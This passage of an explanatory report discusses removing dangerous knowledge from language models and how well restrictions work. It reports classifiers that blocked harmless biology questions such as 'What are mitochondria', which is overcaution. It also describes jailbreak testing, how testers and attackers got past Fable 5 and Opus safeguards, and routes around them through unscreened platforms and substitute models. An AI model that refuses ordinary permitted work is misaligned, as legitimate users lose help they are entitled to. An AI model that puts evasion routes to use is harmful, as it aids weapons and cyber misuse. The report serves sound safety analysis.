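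Retraining is a harder test, and models relearned a subject faster after RMU than when it had been filtered from their training data. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text. After RMU, the model predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model within 50 steps (about 13 million biology tokens). Models trained without articles classified as biology needed at least 325 steps. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medicine. Their RMU model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but the loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning started. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model trained with token removal.

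Such a fast recovery suggests that most of the knowledge stayed in the model. RMU appears to disrupt the model's access to it, and a little training restores that access. RMU therefore offers almost no protection for an open-weight model, since anyone who can fine-tune the model can run 50 steps.

### Confining a subject to separable weights

A model's knowledge of a subject is normally spread through its weights and mixed with everything else it has learned, which makes it hard to remove after training. Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used a method called selective gradient masking to train models so that knowledge of an unwanted subject would collect in a small reserved part of each layer. In the biology experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.

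Training then depends on each text's label. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on an article clearly about something else, the developer switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When the label is uncertain, all the weights train as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

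The main advantage of selective gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it in full. With masking, the missed article still mostly changes the reserved weights, because those weights already handle biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text.

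In the biology experiment, the method removed more biology than filtering did for any given level of general knowledge. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after a strict filter that had also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. However, the model was tiny by commercial standards, and biology made up nearly 4% of its training text, probably a much larger share than weapons material has in real training data.

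Shilov and colleagues also noticed that one training run produces two models, one from before the deletion and one from after it. A developer could give the complete model to trusted users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, beside a large core. The output of such a layer is

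h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is either 1 or 0, which switches a module on or off. A hospital laboratory might get a model with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off, and a security company might get the reverse. Both would use the same core.

During training, text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module and updates the core only some of the time. Updating the core more often makes the model better at the subject but leaves more knowledge of the subject in the core. Core training sometimes includes a randomly chosen module, so that the core works whether or not a module is on.

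Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate filtered model for every set of permissions. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss, so 1 means full ability and 0 means nothing learned. On children's stories sorted by topic, a GRAM model with 26 million weights scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models, and took one training run instead of five. GRAM again matched filtering on both retained and removed subjects in an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. It stayed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

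A modular model would change what a developer can promise about trusted access. Someone who defeats Fable 5's classifiers reaches the same knowledge Mythos 5 has, but would find much less virology knowledge in a modular model with the virology module off. A developer could also publish the core as an open-weight model and keep the modules on its own servers. However, the resistance tests used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what the developer removed.

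### Training against a subject

A filter throws away its best examples of what the model should not know. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put them to use. They first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

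θ ← θ − η∇L (ordinary text)

θ ← θ + cη∇L (medical text)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇L is the direction in which loss rises fastest, η is the step size, and c makes the suppression step larger, usually five times. This is gradient ascent again, but during pretraining instead of after it. The ordinary steps in between continually repair the damage to other subjects.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

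| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed by more than 20, and the advantage grew with every increase in size. General performance hardly changed. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than it did under document filtering alone, but less than under token filtering or RMU.

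Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. A hobbyist could gather that much medical text in an afternoon. The counts also depend heavily on the set-up. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo a filter on a much smaller model, because they used different texts and a different standard of recovery. The ratios within one experiment are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

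Held-out loss is an imperfect guide to danger. It falls when a model learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which may happen well before the model can diagnose anything. A model could also predict papers on pathogens quite well and still be no help to someone whose experiment keeps failing. High loss, however, makes it unlikely that a model has much detailed knowledge of the subject.

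Loss before an attack is a poor guide to how well a model will resist one. In an experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, a 113-million-weight model's medical loss rose by 10.99 when the ordinary steps and the suppression steps shared the optimiser's running record of past adjustments, but by only 0.47 when they kept separate records. The first model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge, yet restoring that knowledge took almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both. The first model had also been badly damaged in biology.

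They also tested the models on medical exam questions, measuring the probability each model gave to the correct answers. After a longer attack, equal to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed models still did worse on these questions than models with document filtering alone. By then they were level with the token-filtered models, so suppression had delayed the attack but gave no lasting advantage over the best filter. No one has yet shown that these results hold for weapons knowledge or for models hundreds of times larger.

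### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied removal to a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 trained further, with much more reinforcement learning (training by reward). During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026).

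Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must find a way to run any code on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

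The new training had added 57.2 percentage points, and the removal reversed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which may matter to an attacker who needs a particular exploit to work. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the one Moonshot had already published. The UK's AI Security Institute later found the released model about level with Mythos 5, the version for vetted users, on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

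The likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw is mostly programming. It requires reading code closely, understanding how memory works, and trying things until one succeeds, all of which a model can practise on harmless tasks. Moonshot's comparison doesn't quite prove this, because its filter may have missed some security material and K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

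The experiments with medicine had an easier target. Glarou and Jaggi define the abilities they want to suppress as those a model can acquire only from text on the subject. Much of virology fits that definition, because nobody can work out from general reasoning how a particular strain behaves in a particular cell line. Hacking fits it less well, and frontier LLM development probably fits it worse still, because it consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments. A company that sells a coding model could hardly delete those skills, which leaves it with refusals, classifiers and hidden weakening.

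The table compares the methods as they stand in late 2026. Precision means how well a method separates the unwanted subject from its neighbours.

| Method | Precision | Side effects | Reversibility | Suitability for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Low, because it discards harmless text along with the target | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | Fine-tuning restores the subject, and a prompt can supply missing facts | Good for subjects that depend on specialised texts, weak for hacking |
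| Token filtering | Higher, but poor at distinctions within the removed subject | Slight loss in biology when medicine is the target | Usually takes more fine-tuning than document filtering | As for document filtering, with tests only up to 1.8 billion weights |
| Unlearning | Low for harmful and harmless uses of one concept | Can ruin harmless answers | Brief fine-tuning restores most of the subject | Poor |
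| Selective gradient masking | High even with many labelling errors | 5% to 6% more computing | About as hard to undo as strict filtering; the developer can keep a complete copy | Promising, with tests only on very small models |
| Modular pretraining (GRAM) | Close to that of separately filtered models | Small loss in general ability | The developer can switch a subject back on; outsiders must fine-tune | Promising if the developer leaves the modules out of the download |
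| Suppression during pretraining (DETER) | Fairly high, with some spillover | Biology suffers when medicine is the target | Over 20 times the fine-tuning of document filtering at one billion weights, but still a small amount | Promising as an addition to filtering, with tests only up to one billion weights |

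## Do these restrictions prevent misuse?

A restriction prevents misuse only when three conditions hold together. The model's help would have made the difference between failure and success, the safeguard holds against the person asking, and that person can't get equal help elsewhere. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure of protection:

P = U × H × N

U is the share of attempts in which the model's help would turn failure into success. H is the chance that the safeguard holds, and N is the chance that the attacker finds no substitute. With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, P is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, so the restriction prevents 27% of attempts. In another 23%, the attacker succeeds because of AI, either by getting past the safeguard or by using a different model. AI makes no difference to the remaining 50%.

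In this example, a perfect safeguard, with H at 1, would raise P only from 0.27 to 0.30, whereas removing every substitute would raise it to 0.45. Raising U to 1 would have the largest effect, taking P to 0.54, but a higher U means a more dangerous model, which increases both the attacks prevented and the attacks that succeed. Of the two factors worth raising, H and N, N therefore matters more here, but the developer has little control over it.

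Averages can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose that half are novices and half are skilled, again with invented values:

| Attacker | U | H | N | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Skilled | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.4 | 7% |

The three factors still average 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, but the restriction now prevents 35% of all attempts. About nine in ten of the prevented attempts are by novices.

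### How much help the models give

Anthropic ran its biology and chemistry trials on an early version of Mythos 5 without harmlessness training. The results therefore describe what an attacker might gain if every safeguard failed.

In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. They worked independently on a problem about novel chemical agents, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. Ratings clustered at "moderate", the level at which participants felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. The plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and scaling up production, which the model could not solve. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference.

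The biology trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in obtaining and producing the material. Stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so the trial can't show how much the model added to what these fifteen people could have done with a search engine.

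A third exercise used a beneficial task, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each teamed up with a language-model expert for 16 hours. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

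Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model could help with novel weapons, but only six teams took part. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it could also have occurred if specialists still had a modest advantage. Every team had the model, so the only evidence of time saved is the graders' estimate.

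Anthropic concluded that an unrestricted Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web's news report on Anthropic's August risk assessment, says the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the older threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about a threshold based on that scenario alone.

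Researchers outside the AI developers have measured larger effects among beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts with internet access on three of the four task sets that experts had attempted. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

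None of this involved laboratory work, and good results at a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) shows how much more a physical test demands. In the randomised trial, novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a way of engineering viruses, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group had language models and the other had the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, a year before Mythos 5. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 covers only plans and predictions, and the company acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs would work.

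Anthropic also found that the model gave more help to people who already knew more. The table above is based on the opposite assumption, that skilled attackers gain least. Swapping the two values of U leaves the averages unchanged but lowers the share of attempts prevented from 35% to 21%. In biology, the people best able to get around a restriction may also benefit most from doing so.

For hacking, Anthropic tested what the models could do by themselves. Fable 5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the gap between Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and Opus 4.8 suggests how much an attacker would gain by defeating the restriction.

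| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Advance through 16 milestones in exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (share reached) | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in fully patched software and gain at least some control over what it writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

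The gain is enormous for writing a complete browser exploit but slight for reproducing a known flaw, so a restriction that blocks both kinds of request is valuable mostly because it blocks requests for complete exploits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no active defenders. The model made only limited progress on a simulated industrial control system.

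Attackers have already done serious damage with weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic assesses this sort of uplift by speed, scale and depth. Such uplift doesn't fit the formula well, because the model may do more to increase the number of attacks a criminal can carry out than the chance that any one of them succeeds.

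### How well the safeguards hold

In Anthropic's ExploitBench test, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some work before the safeguards intervened. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 and didn't publish separate scores for Fable 5.

Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs. To test deliberate evasion, Anthropic prepared offensive tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguard and not the model's limits. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones. The table gives the main results from around the launch in June 2026. Several testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

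| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
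| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one approach, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
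| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

The safeguards looked much stronger in the bounty than in AISI's tests, but the conditions differed. Bounty participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI combined manual and automated methods with help from cybersecurity experts, so its results are the better guide to what a determined specialist can do. AISI warned against using the time it needed to measure the safeguards' relative strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test and was still working when Fable 5 launched.

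Another outside partner tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. Together with AISI's result, this suggests that an attacker can't simply copy an old method, but that an expert can quickly develop a new one for single questions. Long tasks are harder to unlock, and Anthropic focused the classifiers' training on them because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

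The safeguards are probably weaker than the 5% figure suggests. Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated systems, so the automated attacker may have used methods that the classifiers had already learned to recognise. Even so, a fall from 57% to 5% is too large to dismiss. Anthropic's stated aim was for the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

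Evidence from real-world use is encouraging but limited. In the nine months covered by its September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos model, which was distillation. But Fable 5 was available for little more than two of those months, partly because export controls took it offline for much of June. Attackers may also have preferred Anthropic's less restricted models, and the company can only count the misuse it detects.

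Restrictions on the other models had mixed results. Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian operator's openly malicious requests, but the operator still used it to build a Windows surveillance implant. In a biology case, classifiers confined a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how a poxvirus evades immunity. Opus 5 is now the fallback model for flagged biology requests, so users can still get substantial help when the fallback works as intended.

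### Traffic the classifiers never saw

A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to the conversations it screens. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the models' answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges.

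The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding suspicious conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. It thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

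To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might be dual-use. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

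That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's ability to flag dangerous conversations. People read only 92 transcripts, so they almost certainly would not have read a dangerous conversation that the model failed to flag. Automated review is also weakest when a request looks like ordinary science, as dual-use requests often do.

The disclosure also undermined an earlier assurance. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed the classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempt from them among the protections. But tens of thousands of contractors were in effect exempt without that vetting. Anthropic now rates the February risk as low instead of very low, and it considers other undiscovered gaps more likely than it did before.

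A separate incident on the same platforms involved a stronger model. A few contractors at outside vendors obtained an API key that gave them access to models beyond their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

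Such gaps lower H in the formula, but no jailbreak test would reveal them. If the classifiers work 99% of the time on the routes they cover, but cover only 90% of an attacker's possible routes, an attacker who picks a route at random is blocked about 89% of the time, while one who knows where the gap is can avoid the classifiers every time.

### Where else attackers can go

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a safeguard worked but the attacker's project continued anyway. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests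 Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator regained access within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and work of this kind could contribute to vaccines. But the case is discouraging as a test of the restriction, because the platform's users could still use another model even though the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original request.

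Open-weight models are a more lasting substitute because nobody can close the user's account. About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network simulations. The lag is somewhat longer counting from Mythos Preview, which performed similarly in AISI's hacking tests and already existed by April. Either way, the most capable open-weight model trailed a restricted closed one by well under a year on this measure.

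The comparison covers only hacking of small networks without active defenders. It doesn't measure how far open-weight models trail in biology, where Moonshot's heavy training on programming would help less. A five-month gap on one test also doesn't mean a five-month gap at the frontier, which keeps moving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test.

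Attackers are already using substitutes. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It explained that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks, which security testers originally developed to probe their clients' defences, let AI agents run attacks. The resellers sell access to a company's model without permission, which makes it harder for the company to identify or ban the real customers.

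The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that offered no new capability. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Much of this activity therefore doesn't require a Mythos-class model. A restriction on advanced exploit-writing won't stop someone from using an older model to find companies that haven't installed last year's updates.

### The case for delay and the case against

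Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this and still think them worthwhile, because a five-month lead gives vetted defenders time to use the unrestricted model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. If a company repairs a flaw before an equally capable open-weight model appears, that model's users can't exploit it.

Making misuse harder also helps. A safeguard that takes specialists days to defeat stops people who lack the skill, time or patience. Others have to make repeated attempts, which can draw attention to them. The blocked chikungunya request led Anthropic to investigate the platform behind it. The company can then ban accounts and revise its classifiers, so the attacker may have to repeat the work.

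Critics can reply that one competent operator can find a way around the restrictions and sell the result to dozens of people who could never have managed it themselves. The benefit of delay also depends on how defenders use the time. Finding 10,000 flaws doesn't repair them, and the NCSC's observations suggest that many organisations leave well-known weaknesses open long after a fix exists.

The critics' case is much stronger once an equally capable model is freely available. If N in the original example falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the restriction prevents 4.5% of attempts instead of 27%, even with the same classifier. Legitimate users still lose the same help, and the developer has to show that the remaining protection justifies that loss. For hacking, an equally capable free model may have appeared within months of Fable 5's release, at least for tasks like those in AISI's simulations. The argument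 for restriction is stronger in biology, because a single success could do far more harm and nobody has shown that an open-weight model is equally capable.

The two sides also disagree about whether to take other developers' behavior as given. Anthropic assesses both its marginal risk, meaning the risk that its models add to those from other developers, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A permissive competitor reduces the marginal risk, because an attacker whom Anthropic turns away can use the competitor's model instead. If every developer relied on that reasoning, however, none would restrict anything. A restriction that achieves little on its own can still matter if other developers adopt it too. Companies that publish powerful open-weight models make a common standard much harder to maintain, since they can't recall the copies if they later change their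 policy.

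## What do restrictions cost people with legitimate questions?

Most of the people a classifier stops are harmless, even when the classifier is very accurate, because so few people ask for anything dangerous. If a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

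Harmful requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of flags that are correct: 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

This classifier blocks about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Lowering the false-positive rate would improve that ratio, while catching the last harmful request would hardly change it. If the rate fell by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,500 requests instead of 9,999, and about 6% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

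Small error rates also add up over a long session. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. But the errors are not independent, because they fall mostly on people who work in or near a restricted subject. Fable 5's launch figure, fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, therefore averages over very different users, including novelists who never saw a fallback and microbiologists who saw them constantly.

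The number of false positives also depends on what counts as harmless. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier flags content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. When a vaccine researcher's question about a virus goes to a weaker model, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, but the researcher still gets a worse answer.

### Fable 5 at launch

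In June 2026, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked much more than research questions. Silicon Canals reports that testers at The Verge and Business Insider asked "What are mitochondria" and got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The same happened with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported fallbacks at the start of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was "Hello". The classifiers also check files and stored memories, so something in the researcher's project may have triggered them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the overblocking became a running joke.

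Anthropic's own test of excessive refusals gives a very different impression. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the app, in a test covering seven languages. But the test counted only requests that the model declined to engage with. It would not count requests that Opus answered after a fallback, so it would miss most of what users were complaining about.

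A false positive can cost money too. To discourage coordinated attacks on its biology, distillation and frontier LLM development classifiers, Anthropic charges for requests they stop before the model has written anything. It says these classifiers have the lowest false-positive rates. Someone they wrongly stop pays for the failed request and then for the Opus answer, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation.

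### How much worse the answers get

The loss depends on the subject and on whether the customer has switched on fallback. The table combines Anthropic's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with independent results from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

| Test | Tasks affected by the safeguards | Fable 5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line coding | 20.9% of trials | 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 |
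| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | About 8% | First place, with Opus 4.8's answers included |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Not reported | 93.18% with fallback, 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on those that fell back |

A fifth of the Terminal-Bench trials hit a safeguard, yet the score fell by only 3.7 points, because Opus 4.8 finished most of those tasks successfully. The loss on the affected trials was larger. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5's 88.0% on the other 79.1% of trials, its score on the affected ones must have been

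(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70%

Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test when it worked alone. Either the affected tasks were unusually hard or a model does worse when it takes over halfway through, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

The default setting matters a lot on GPQA, where the gap between the two scores amounts to about 75 of the 198 questions. A customer with fallback gets correct answers to those questions from Opus, while an API customer who hasn't configured it gets no answer. Across all the subjects in the main index of Vals AI, a testing company, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but a chemist could learn very little from that overall change about what to expect.

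A fallback model probably answers a question about mitochondria as well as the original model would. The difference is greater for professional work. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, Anthropic reports 66.0% for Mythos 5 and 56.9% for Opus 4.8. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

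Even so, the substitute, Opus 4.8, is a strong research tool. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a trial in which Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, an early step in developing many drugs, and succeeded with 14. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The summary figures don't separate the two models, so they can't show how much a scientist loses by having only Opus.

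The safeguards also made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to examine. Evaluators had to search a separate Claude Code log of model switches to find out which model had done the work. Anthropic also required all traffic to be kept for 30 days to help it detect attacks. Running verified evaluations would therefore have exposed the private questions of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, so the Foundation declined to run them.

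### The August revision

Anthropic knew that its launch classifier would block many harmless questions. It had come to doubt that the narrow weapons block on its earlier models was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, without any training for the task, Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could. That virus carries gene therapies into the body, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

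Anthropic also expected capable attackers to disguise their requests as ordinary research. A narrow classifier would have had to distinguish those requests from real research in the cases where that is hardest. So Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology and planned to narrow the restriction later.

It explains the change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless, through dual-use, to clearly harmful. At launch, the classifier's boundary was far into the harmless side, with a wide safety margin between it and dual-use research. In early August, Anthropic moved the boundary much closer to the dual-use requests, after writing detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company.

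In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms or lab results, students, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Dual-use research remained restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Professional researchers have to apply to a verification programme or use Opus.

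The 85% reduction may not have helped those professionals. Suppose 90 of every 100 fallbacks at launch came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research. If the revision removed 85 of the everyday ones, 15 fallbacks would remain, and 10 of them would affect researchers, who would be no better off than before. Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks overall had fallen by 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a weaker result.

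Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a catch rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from letting more of that research through.

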